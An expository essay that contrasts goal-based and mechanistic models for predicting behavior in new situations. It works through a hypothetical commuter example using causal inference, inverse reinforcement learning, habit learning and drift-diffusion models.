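# Predicting what people would do in new situations: goal-based and mechanistic models of agents

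## Goal-based models, mechanistic models and the questions they are asked

A model of an agent is a description of a person, an animal or a machine that can be used to predict what it will do. Such models range from goal-based to mechanistic. A goal-based model consists of aims, beliefs and a planner (a procedure for finding the action that best serves the aims, given the beliefs), and it predicts that the agent will take that action. A mechanistic model represents the process that turns situations into actions, including any habits, rules of thumb and biases. The two often make the same predictions in familiar circumstances, but they can disagree when something changes. Predictions are most useful before such changes, for instance before a city closes a road or a government introduces a tax. This possible disagreement would also be a problem for a "scientist AI", a proposed system that explains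 data about people without pursuing aims of its own.

An example with a hypothetical commuter shows the difference. She can drive to work over a bridge in 20 minutes or through a tunnel in 25. She took the bridge on 90 of the last 100 mornings. Now the bridge route takes 30 minutes, and the tunnel route still takes 25. What will she do?

A goal-based modeler assumes that the driver wants a short drive, and so predicts that she will take the tunnel as soon as she knows about the delay. A modeler of habits assumes that a familiar junction triggers a familiar turn, and predicts that she will keep taking the bridge, at least for a while. Both models can explain the 100 mornings. The bridge took 20 minutes on every one of them, so the record doesn't show what she does when it is delayed.

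### Between aims and processes

The commuter's beliefs matter as much as her goals. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) imagines an experimenter who rewards a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If the man is shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, the safe prediction is that he will press the button under the line that looks longer to him. Similarly, a goal-based model predicts that a commuter who has not heard about the delay will take the bridge, so one slow crossing does not refute the model.

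This flexibility has a drawback. Dennett observes that when somebody acts unexpectedly, people first revise what they think he knew (he must not have heard) or how much he cared, and only later doubt that he is rational. A modeler can keep making such repairs for a long time, giving the commuter a delay in hearing news, then a dislike of tunnels, then a penalty for changing routes, then mornings when she doesn't think about the route at all. With each repair, the predictions depend less on her aims and more on an account of the process behind her choices. Dennett says that predicting from aims eventually becomes so cumbersome that the predictor drops the assumption of rationality. A modeler can also start with a mechanistic model of the commuter and include a planner that runs on some mornings and not on others.

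People use the word "mechanistic" for two kinds of model. One is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as "takes the bridge with probability 0.9". Fitting such a rule directly to recorded situations and actions is called behavioral cloning, and it involves no claim about what goes on inside the commuter. The other is a model of the causal process inside her, which is much more ambitious. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, draw this distinction for simulations of social life built on language models. A barometer predicts the weather but does not produce it. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will reproduce human skill at multiplication, though few people multiply that way. The term "mechanistic model" is best kept for the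 causal kind, which can still include goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, apply "mechanistic" to research that searches the internal states of AI systems for goals.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he calls the physical, design and intentional stances. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) illustrates the first two with an alarm clock. From the physical stance, one predicts from the clock's materials and the laws of physics, as one must if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the clock will work as designed and ring at the hour set on the dial. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it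 will act to get what it wants. Dennett's 1971 example is a chess computer so complicated that even its designers can't predict its moves from its program, so its opponent does better to look for the best move and expect the computer to play it. The intentional stance is another name for goal-based prediction. The design stance matches mechanistic models only loosely, because it assumes that every part works properly, while a mechanistic model of a person also has to cover the parts that work badly.

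### A notation for change

Probability theory alone cannot express the difference between observing a change and making one. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that a probability distribution does not determine how it would change if outside conditions changed. That information has to come from assumptions about which relationships stay the same.

Structural causal models make those assumptions explicit. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, such a model has four parts: background variables $U$, whose values come from outside the model; the variables $V$ that the model explains; a function for each of these,

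$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i),$$

which computes its value from its direct causes $pa_i$ and its own background factors $u_i$; and a probability distribution over $U$. An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, deletes the function for $X$, puts the constant $x$ in its place and leaves every other function alone. The expression $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ in the altered model. There are gentler interventions too. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes "imperfect" ones, which swap a function for another with the same inputs. A navigation app that made the commuter respond more sharply to the travel times she already knew about would be one.

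Both kinds of agent model fit into this notation. The commuter's route is one of the variables, and the models differ in the function that determines it. In a goal-based model, the inputs include travel times, which affect her route through her beliefs. A model of pure habit leaves travel times out, which implies that her route would stay the same if they changed and the other inputs were held fixed.

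### Four questions about one commuter

An ordinary forecast is about a morning like the others. If nothing has changed, the record of her past routes is enough to predict that there is a probability of about 0.9 that she will take the bridge tomorrow.

An out-of-distribution forecast concerns a situation unlike those in the data, whatever the cause, such as the 30-minute bridge. Modelers usually check a forecasting rule by holding back part of the data and testing the rule on it, a method called cross-validation. The 0.9 rule would pass, but that wouldn't show that it works for a 30-minute bridge, because the mornings held back also had a 20-minute bridge. *Understanding regression models and regression coefficients* (2013), a discussion on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that "nothing, including cross-validation, will save us" if future cases may differ from past ones in unknown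 ways.

An interventional question is about what would happen if somebody changed something from outside, and the change may be to a thoroughly familiar value. Suppose, just for illustration, that the ten tunnel mornings have a simple explanation. On those days she had a meeting across town, left home early for it and took the tunnel. On the other 90 she left at the usual hour and took the bridge. With $M$ for the meeting, $E$ for leaving early and $R$ for the route, the model is

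$$M \leftarrow U, \qquad E \leftarrow M, \qquad R \leftarrow \text{tunnel if } M = 1, \text{ otherwise bridge},$$

where $U$ equals 1 on a tenth of mornings. A neighbor who sees her leave early can forecast the tunnel with certainty. Now her employer moves everyone's hours forward, and she leaves early every day. The operation $do(E = 1)$ deletes the middle equation, but the route still depends on the meeting, so the probability of the tunnel is 0.1. The neighbor's rule, right on 100 mornings out of 100, now fails on nine days in ten.

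(A single event can raise both of the last two questions. If the city narrowed the bridge and thereby slowed it to 30 minutes, that would be an intervention and also a situation outside the data.)

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular past case. Last Tuesday the commuter left at the usual hour and took the bridge. Would she have taken the tunnel if she had left early? *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists three steps for answering such a question: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background conditions from what happened. She took the bridge, so there was no meeting. Action replaces the equation for $E$ with $E \leftarrow 1$. Prediction runs the altered model with Tuesday's background conditions, and she still takes the bridge. The probability of the tunnel is therefore 0 for last Tuesday, compared with 1 when someone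 observes an early departure and 0.1 when someone imposes one.

### Why forecasting well is not enough

Those three numbers depend on the equations, which the records do not determine. A second model could keep every equation except the last and let the route depend on the hour, so that she takes the tunnel if $E = 1$ and the bridge otherwise. Perhaps she likes the tunnel only when it is empty. This model generates exactly the same mornings, meetings included, but makes all three probabilities 1. No number of further ordinary mornings would distinguish the two models. In Pearl's terms, the effect of leaving early is not identified, meaning that two models can satisfy the same assumptions and generate the same data but give different answers.

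The error can reverse the sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population of patients in which 74 percent of those who take a drug survive, against 32 percent of those who don't. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if no one did. In their example, doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease have, and the drug harms everyone else. A forecaster could predict survival well from prescriptions as long as doctors kept prescribing the same way. Similarly, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that an AI video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable about what an intervention would do.

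Experiments settle the interventional question about the drug, but they don't always settle counterfactual ones. Suppose a city lights a warning sign on randomly chosen mornings and finds that half of all drivers take the tunnel whether the sign is on or off. Perhaps every driver ignores the sign. Or perhaps half the drivers switch to the tunnel when the sign is on, and the other half switch away from it because they expect a crowd. The averages are the same in both cases, but a driver who saw the sign lit would have gone the other way without it only in the second case. Pearl makes the same point about deaths in a clinical trial, where no patient can go through the trial twice.

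Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost all structural causal models, observational data leave some interventional questions open, and even complete experimental data leave some counterfactual questions open. They note that this does not prove causal inference impossible. Data combined with assumptions about what causes what can often answer a question that the data alone cannot, so Bareinboim (2025) treats whether a question can be answered as depending on the question, the assumptions and the data together. Goal-based and mechanistic models each add an assumption of this kind. A goal-based model assumes that an agent's aims stay fixed as circumstances change and that its behavior follows from those aims, while a mechanistic model assumes that the process producing the behavior stays fixed, including its flaws.

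### The dispute

The case for goals starts from novelty. Close both the bridge and the tunnel, and open a ferry. A record of the commuter's turns at the junction has no entry for ferries, while somebody who knows that she has to be at work by nine can make a good guess at which sailing she will catch. Dennett gives the example of a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. Move the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned a bodily movement, it would now jab its nose into empty air, and of course one expects it to take a fifth step. (He offers this as obvious and reports no experiment.)

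Dennett's later thought experiment is stronger. Martians with perfect physics can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. One of them competes with a human to predict what will follow from a telephone call in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. The human immediately predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour, with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every turn and use of the brakes. But the trip could have gone in countless other ways with the same result, because the driver corrects for whatever gets in his way. Dennett concludes that a predictor who sees only the movements misses a real pattern. That pattern supports only coarse predictions, which would be enough for many questions about policy. He concedes, for example, that nobody can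 use it to forecast a stock trader's exact orders, only that the trader won't buy utilities today.

The case for mechanistic models starts with the reason for those successes. Dennett writes that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The prediction works because the subjects are good at arithmetic, and it would hold equally well for Martians one could talk to. It carries no information about how the subjects do arithmetic or when they will slip. Dennett calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" for this reason, and he thinks theorists should move to the design stance whenever they can. Someone predicting what people will do in a strange situation particularly wants to know about the slips. A habit that served the commuter well when the bridge took 20 minutes is a liability when it takes 30, and her aims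 don't indicate how long the habit will last. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that, for interventions nobody has tried, a modeler's grounds for trusting the output come from a plausible mechanism.

Goals are also harder to identify than they look in the ferry example. A mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to decide how finely to specify a goal. The commuter may want the shortest drive, or to arrive by nine, or to avoid tunnels unless she is expected across town. Each of these goals fits her 100 mornings fairly well, allowing for a little noise, but they give different predictions about the slow bridge.

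Defenders of goal-based models can reply that mechanisms are no easier to identify than goals. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact form of the causal mechanisms may be impossible in complex settings that involve people, and a modeler who has the wrong mechanism will carry the mistake into every new situation. Goals can at least be guessed from what people need and what they say they want. How good the guess has to be depends on how often people rethink what would serve them when their situation changes, which has to be measured by experiment.

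## How a goal-based model predicts by replanning

To predict what a person will do, a modeler using a goal-based model describes the person's situation as a decision problem and uses their past behavior to infer what they want. The modeler then changes the description to match the new situation and solves the problem again, assuming the person still wants the same things. This second step is called replanning, and its solution is the prediction.

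### The commute as a decision problem

The usual description is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it by five components: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; a reward function $R$, which puts a number on what the agent wants; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

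For the commuter, the states are the junction, the bridge, the tunnel and the office. At the junction she has two actions, and each minute of driving earns a reward of −1. Over such a short trip, $\gamma$ can be 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward from every state, and one can find it by working backward from the end:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

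Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and choosing optimally from then on, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best action. The office has value 0, so from the junction, taking the bridge is worth −20 and taking the tunnel is worth −25. $T$ represents uncertainty about what happens after each action. If the bridge opened for ships on a quarter of mornings and delayed her by 20 minutes each time, taking it would be worth −25 on average, the same as the tunnel.

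### Inferring what she wants

A perfect minimizer of driving time would have taken the bridge on all 100 mornings, and the commuter took it on 90. Modelers usually allow for such departures with softmax choice:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how sensitive she is to differences in value. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. In between, she picks slightly worse actions more often than much worse ones.

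Besides convenience, one reason to use the formula is that the softmax policy is the most random of all policies that achieve a given average reward, so it adds the least to what the modeler has assumed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure how well a goal predicts behavior. In its example, a mouse heads toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the best-fitting sensitivity is $\beta = \ln 2$. Doubling both rewards and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions, so a value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the units of reward.

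With minutes as the unit, the commuter's sensitivity follows from her record. The bridge is five minutes faster and the odds in its favor are 9 to 1, so $e^{5\beta} = 9$ and

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 9}{5} \approx 0.44 \text{ per minute}.$$

This calculation takes for granted that she cares about minutes. The more general problem, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the reward function itself from recorded states and actions, usually with the dynamics known. Modelers often score each action on several features, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

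$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score on feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The commuter's features might be minutes, tolls and traffic lights. Researchers then look for the weights that best explain the record. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced maneuvers. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a version based on the same principle of maximum randomness the most popular formulation. Many reward functions will fit any one record, so every method needs a further way to choose among them.

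One way is to start with prior probabilities for the possible goals and apply Bayes' rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it as

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment}).$$

The first factor on the right comes from a planner that chooses actions by softmax. Inverse planning means running that planner in reverse, from actions to goals.

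### Solving the problem again

Now the bridge takes 30 minutes. The modeler changes that one number and keeps both the reward of −1 per minute and the sensitivity of 0.44. The bridge is now worth −30 and the tunnel is still worth −25, so

$$P(\text{bridge}) = \frac{e^{-30\beta}}{e^{-30\beta} + e^{-25\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+9} = 0.10.$$

The forecast has gone from 0.90 to 0.10, although the data include no mornings with a slow bridge. It would be 0.50 if the bridge took 25 minutes and about 0.39 if it took 26. These figures are approximate because 100 mornings are too few to estimate her sensitivity precisely. Even if every assumption is right, a rough 95 percent interval for the 0.10 runs from 0.05 to 0.18.

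The same method works for actions she has never taken. Suppose a ferry opens that gets her to work in 22 minutes, while the bridge still takes 30 and the tunnel 25. The model gives the ferry a probability of 0.77, the tunnel 0.21 and the bridge 0.02.

A modeler who is unsure of her goal can average the forecasts. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2006), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, give the formula for behavior $a'$ in a new environment $w'$, after observing behavior $a$ in the old environment $w$:

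$$P(a' \mid a, w, w') = \sum_{g} P(a' \mid g, w')\, P(g \mid a, w, w').$$

Suppose the commuter either wants a short drive or likes crossing the bridge, and the modeler starts out thinking the short drive is four times as likely. Either goal would lead her to take the bridge nine times in ten on ordinary mornings, so her record on those mornings leaves the odds at 4 to 1. On a slow morning, she would take the tunnel with probability 0.9 if she wants a short drive and 0.1 if she likes crossing the bridge. Weighting these by the probability of each goal gives a forecast of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ for the tunnel. If she takes the tunnel on the first slow morning, the odds rise to 36 to 1, and the forecast for the second is 0.88.

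### A counterfactual morning

Would she have taken the bridge on one of the ten mornings she took the tunnel, if the bridge had needed only 15 minutes instead of its usual 20? Softmax choice gives the probability of each route, but answering a counterfactual question like this also requires an account of the randomness behind her choices. In the standard account, a new random term is added to each route's value every morning, and she takes the route with the higher total. If the terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, her choices follow the softmax formula exactly.

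Only the difference between the two terms affects her choice. Call it $m$, the extra appeal of the tunnel on a given morning, measured in minutes of driving. It might reflect a radio report or a mood. Its distribution is

$$P(m > x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta x}}.$$

The calculation again goes through abduction, action and prediction. She took the tunnel although it was five minutes slower, so abduction gives $m > 5$, which happens on a tenth of mornings. Action sets the bridge to 15 minutes and leaves $m$ alone. The tunnel is now ten minutes slower, so she would still take it only if $m > 10$, which happens on 1 morning in 82. Prediction combines the two:

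$$P(\text{switch}) = 1 - \frac{P(m > 10)}{P(m > 5)} = 1 - \frac{1/82}{1/10} \approx 0.88.$$

In a thousand ordinary mornings, she would take the tunnel on about 100. On about 12 of those, the tunnel would appeal to her enough that she would choose it even over a 15-minute trip by bridge.

For a new morning with a 15-minute bridge, the forecast is higher, 81/82 or about 0.99. The counterfactual figure is lower because her choice of the tunnel is evidence that something unusual favored it that day, and that would still have been true if the bridge had been faster. A modeler who drew fresh noise for the imagined morning would ignore that evidence and get 0.99. But holding the noise fixed is an assumption that we can't confirm from her record. It makes sense if the noise stands for a radio report, but less sense if she more or less tosses a coin at the junction, because the coin might have landed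 differently.

### Why aims might carry over

The procedure relies on the idea that rewards transfer to new situations better than policies do. Arora and Doshi trace this argument to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). A policy is tied to the dynamics under which the agent used it. Even a slight change in those dynamics, such as in how reliably actions have their intended effects, can make the policy useless, and there may be no straightforward way to revise it. The reward function stays the same after such a change, and if the environment gains new states, the modeler may only have to extend the function to cover them. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

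The commuter example shows why this is plausible. The policy "takes the bridge with probability 0.9" combines what she wants with how long the routes used to take. When the bridge slows down, the modeler can't tell from the 0.9 how far to adjust it. The goal-based model stores her wants and the travel times separately, so the modeler can update only the times.

A roughly correct reward function may be enough for building a machine that does a job well, but it is less reliable for predicting behavior. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) describes a measure of distance between reward functions. When two reward functions are close by this measure, the policies they lead to earn similar rewards, even if the dynamics change. But those policies can still choose different actions. If the bridge took 25 minutes and the tunnel 25 and a half, a tiny error in the reward function could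 reverse the predicted route, even though the two differ by only 30 seconds.

### Infants and adults as forecasters

People seem to predict one another in this way from a very early age. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) argued that the real test of whether a baby attributes a goal is whether the baby expects a sensible new action when the situation changes. They used habituation, a method that relies on infants looking longer at events they don't expect.

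The infants watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a rectangle to approach a large circle, repeated until it was familiar. The researchers then removed the rectangle. In one test the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it moved in a straight line, which the infants had not seen before. The infants looked longer at the jump, although a baby who had learned only the movement should have found the straight line more surprising. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports the same pattern at nine months.

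A control group of infants saw the same curved path with no obstacle in the way, and afterward they looked equally long at both tests. So a simple preference for watching jumps can't explain the first group's behavior. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe found a similar pattern when they ran a similar experiment on their model. After training with an obstacle, the model assigned a much higher probability to the straight path than to the curved one. When the training had no obstacle, it inferred that the agent wanted to pass through some point along the way, and it rated the two paths about equally.

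In the three experiments in the 2009 paper, adults made finer judgments. They watched "aliens", small circles moving through a simple maze, and the researchers compared their ratings with four models. The first model assumes a single fixed goal, the second lets the goal change along the way, and the third allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal. The fourth is a shortcut that doesn't weigh the whole path and assumes the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved toward.

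In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings, corrected for overfitting.

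| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths clearly led toward one goal. It failed when people used the alien's earlier choices. In some mazes, an alien walked around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shorter way to goal B. People then rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while the latest steps fit both goals equally well. They had apparently reasoned that an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

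The third experiment comes closest to forecasting in a new situation, although only the starting place was new and the maze and goal stayed the same. It also distinguishes the models most clearly. People predicted a detour through a particular spot when aliens had gone out of their way to pass through it before, and they were more confident when those earlier detours had begun from different places. Only the subgoal model reproduced this pattern.

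The infants and adults in these experiments expected the circles to replan, but this doesn't show that real people do, because the circles were animations whose paths the experimenters chose. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may be close to optimal when finding their way around, which would make the expectation accurate. They also mention the possibility that people's models of one another are simpler than people's actual behavior, just as intuitions about physics are often simpler than the physics itself.

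### What has to hold

A reward function gives the right forecast in a new situation only if the person's aims stay the same, the modeler is right about the person's beliefs, its features cover whatever matters in the new setting, and the person plans the way the model assumes.

People's goals can change at the same time as their circumstances, or because of them. In their work on repeated inverse reinforcement learning, Jiang and Singh explicitly assume stable goals, with one reward function holding across a series of tasks with different dynamics. But suppose the commuter's employer introduces flexible hours in the same month as the bridge slows down, so a minute on the road matters half as much to her. Her odds of choosing the faster route fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the probability that she takes the bridge is 0.25 instead of 0.10. Letting goals change freely doesn't solve the problem. In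 the third maze experiment, the changing-goals model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes and erratic movement.

Mistaken beliefs can also make a forecast wrong. Csibra and Gergely note that predicting from goals and the actual state of the world works only while people's beliefs match reality. For a commuter who hasn't heard about the delay, the modeler has to replan with the old travel times, which puts the bridge back at 0.90. A modeler can also try to infer beliefs, as *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) does for simulated agents that catch fireflies in a virtual world. The method assumes that agents know the basic structure of their task but may be wrong about its parameters. That would suit a commuter who is wrong about the length of the delay, but not one who has never heard of the ferry.

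Missing features are harder to notice, because the old data can't show the effect of a feature that never varied. If the city puts an eight-dollar toll on the bridge, data from 100 toll-free mornings can't show how many extra minutes she would travel to save eight dollars. The ferry forecast of 0.77 also assumes that she doesn't get seasick. In the maze experiments, the single-goal model could not represent a place that an alien wanted to pass through, and its predictions for new starting places were useless.

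Sometimes the missing feature is how something is done. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe a study in which infants watched an adult switch on a light box with her forehead. A week later, most of the infants who had seen her do this with her hands free used their own foreheads, while most of those who had seen her holding a blanket around herself just used their hands. The infants seem to have treated using the forehead as part of the goal only when the adult could easily have done otherwise.

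The assumption about planning covers what kinds of mistakes people make as well as how well they plan. Softmax choice can predict wrongly even for someone who cares only about travel time. If the city opens a second 25-minute tunnel beside the first, while the bridge still takes 20 minutes, the model treats the new tunnel as a separate option. It then lowers the probability that she takes the bridge from 0.90 to 0.82, although the new tunnel offers her nothing the first didn't. Other planning models build in particular biases, so they make different predictions from the same goals.

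The commuter may also not be planning at all. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to replan as essential for robots in uncertain surroundings. Engineers can build that ability into a robot, but the commuter may have compared the routes once, years ago, and driven out of habit ever since. In that case, the sensitivity of 0.44 measures how regular her routine is rather than how much she minds a delay, and a ten-minute slowdown might leave the probability that she takes the bridge close to 0.90.

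## How a mechanistic model predicts from habits and processes

If the commuter has stopped comparing routes, a forecast has to be based on the process that now produces her choice. Modelers describe that process in varying detail. A simple description lists what she does in each situation. More detailed ones add how experience changes her choices, or how she makes a single decision from beginning to end.

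### Copying the record

Behavioral cloning needs only pairs of situations and actions. A modeler picks a family of policies and looks for the member that makes the recorded actions most probable. As *Physical AI* (2026) describes it, this means minimizing the negative log-likelihood

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the person took in situation $s_t$. If the commuter's policy is a single probability $p$ of taking the bridge, the loss is $-90 \ln p - 10 \ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.90$.

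This policy doesn't use travel time as an input, so its forecast for the 30-minute bridge is 0.90 both on the first slow morning and a year later. Adding it wouldn't help, because any curve that passes through 0.90 at 20 minutes fits the record equally well, whether it drops to 0.10 at 30 minutes or stays flat. If the record included slow mornings, cloning could learn how she responds to them without explaining why.

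Long sequences are also hard to forecast because running the policy forward can lead to situations that the person never got into and the training data don't cover. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a policy can make few errors in the person's situations and many in the ones it reaches itself. Suppose the simulated commuter takes a wrong turn that the real one never took. The policy has no data for that street, so its next action is a guess, which may lead it still farther from anything in the record. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls these compounding errors. Robot builders can ask an expert what to do in the new situations and add the answers to the data. To do the same for the commuter, a forecaster would have to ask her what she would do on streets she has never driven, and rely on her answer being accurate.

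### Learning from each trip

A stored-value learner keeps one number for each action and adjusts it after each experience:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,].$$

The inputs are the action $a$ and the reward $r$ that followed. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves toward the latest reward. Softmax then turns the stored values into choice probabilities, as in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, which fits a model of this type to people's choices. The formula looks like the goal-based one, but here $Q$ is a running average of rewards from past trips, computed without planning. According to *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, some researchers equate habits with such stored values, so that a person acting from habit acts on past rewards and not on what would serve her needs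 now.

In this example, the commuter's stored values start at −20 for the bridge and −25 for the tunnel, with the same sensitivity of 0.44 per minute and a learning rate of 0.1. She starts with a 0.90 probability of choosing the bridge. Her first slow crossing gives a reward of −30, so the bridge's stored value moves a tenth of the way from −20 to −30, to −21. After $n$ slow crossings, the stored value is $-30 + 10 \times 0.9^n$.

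| Slow bridge trips so far | Stored value of the bridge | Probability of the bridge next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −21.0 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −22.7 | 0.73 |
| 5 | −24.1 | 0.60 |
| 6 | −24.7 | 0.53 |
| 7 | −25.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | −26.5 | 0.34 |
| 20 | −28.8 | 0.16 |

After seven slow trips, the bridge's stored value falls below the tunnel's. Those trips take about ten mornings on average, because she takes the tunnel on some mornings. The probability that she takes the bridge eventually approaches 0.10, which replanning gives as soon as she knows about the delay. So the stored-value learner and the goal-based model predict the same eventual behavior but differ for the two weeks or so before it. The learner predicts how her choices change over time, which a modeler can check morning by morning.

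It also predicts that she will be slower to come back to the bridge. Suppose the stored value of the bridge has fallen to −30 when the city restores the 20-minute crossing. She again needs seven trips before the bridge looks better than the tunnel, but at first she takes it only one morning in ten, and she learns nothing about it on the other mornings. The seven trips therefore take about 33 mornings. A radio report that the bridge is clear makes no difference in this model, since only a crossing changes the stored value.

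The learning rate of 0.1 is an assumption. At 0.2 the tunnel overtakes the bridge after four slow trips, and at 0.05 it takes fourteen. The modeler can't tell which rate is right from the 100 ordinary mornings, because if the stored values had already reached −20 and −25, every trip went as expected and she had nothing to learn. New options are even harder to predict. The ferry has no stored value, so the modeler has to supply one, whereas the goal-based model needed only the length of the crossing. With a starting value of 0 she almost certainly takes the ferry, because 0 is higher than −20, and with a starting value of −40 she almost never tries it.

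People also may not learn this way. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed seven datasets covering 594 people who learned from rewards. The best explanation combined a fast process that relies on working memory with a slower, habit-like one, and neither was a standard value-updating rule. If the same holds for driving, the smooth decline in the table is probably wrong in its details. The commuter could remember yesterday's delay and switch to the tunnel after a trip or two, or a process that strengthens whatever she repeats could keep her on the bridge for more than ten mornings. Experiments on habit can test how long people actually keep repeating a choice.

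### Following one decision

The drift-diffusion model describes what happens between seeing two options and choosing one. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, write the process as

$$R_{t+1} = R_t + v + s_t.$$

Here $R_t$ is the balance of evidence at step $t$, $v$ is the drift rate (the average strength of the evidence) and $s_t$ is random noise with an average of zero. The person chooses one option if $R$ reaches an upper threshold at $a$, and the other if it reaches a lower threshold at 0. The inputs are the drift rate, the distance between the thresholds, the starting point and the time spent on anything besides deciding, such as reading the sign and moving a hand. The output is a probability for each choice and a distribution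 of response times, which neither a cloned route policy nor a stored-value learner provides.

When the evidence starts halfway between the thresholds and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the choice probabilities have a simple form. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, give equations that come to

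$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{2v}\,(2P - 1).$$

To give the commuter's probability of 0.90, $av$ must equal $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. This is the softmax formula again, with $av$ in place of the five-minute difference times her sensitivity. The goal-based model uses a single number for what is here the product of how much evidence she requires before turning and how good that evidence is.

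Modelers usually represent time pressure by moving the thresholds closer together. If she is in a hurry and $a$ halves, $av$ halves too. The probability that she takes the bridge falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and her average decision takes less than a third as long. If she is tired instead, and fatigue halves the drift rate, the probability also falls to 0.75, but her decisions take 25 percent longer on average than before. Someone who recorded only her routes, and not her decision times, could not tell whether she was hurried or tired.

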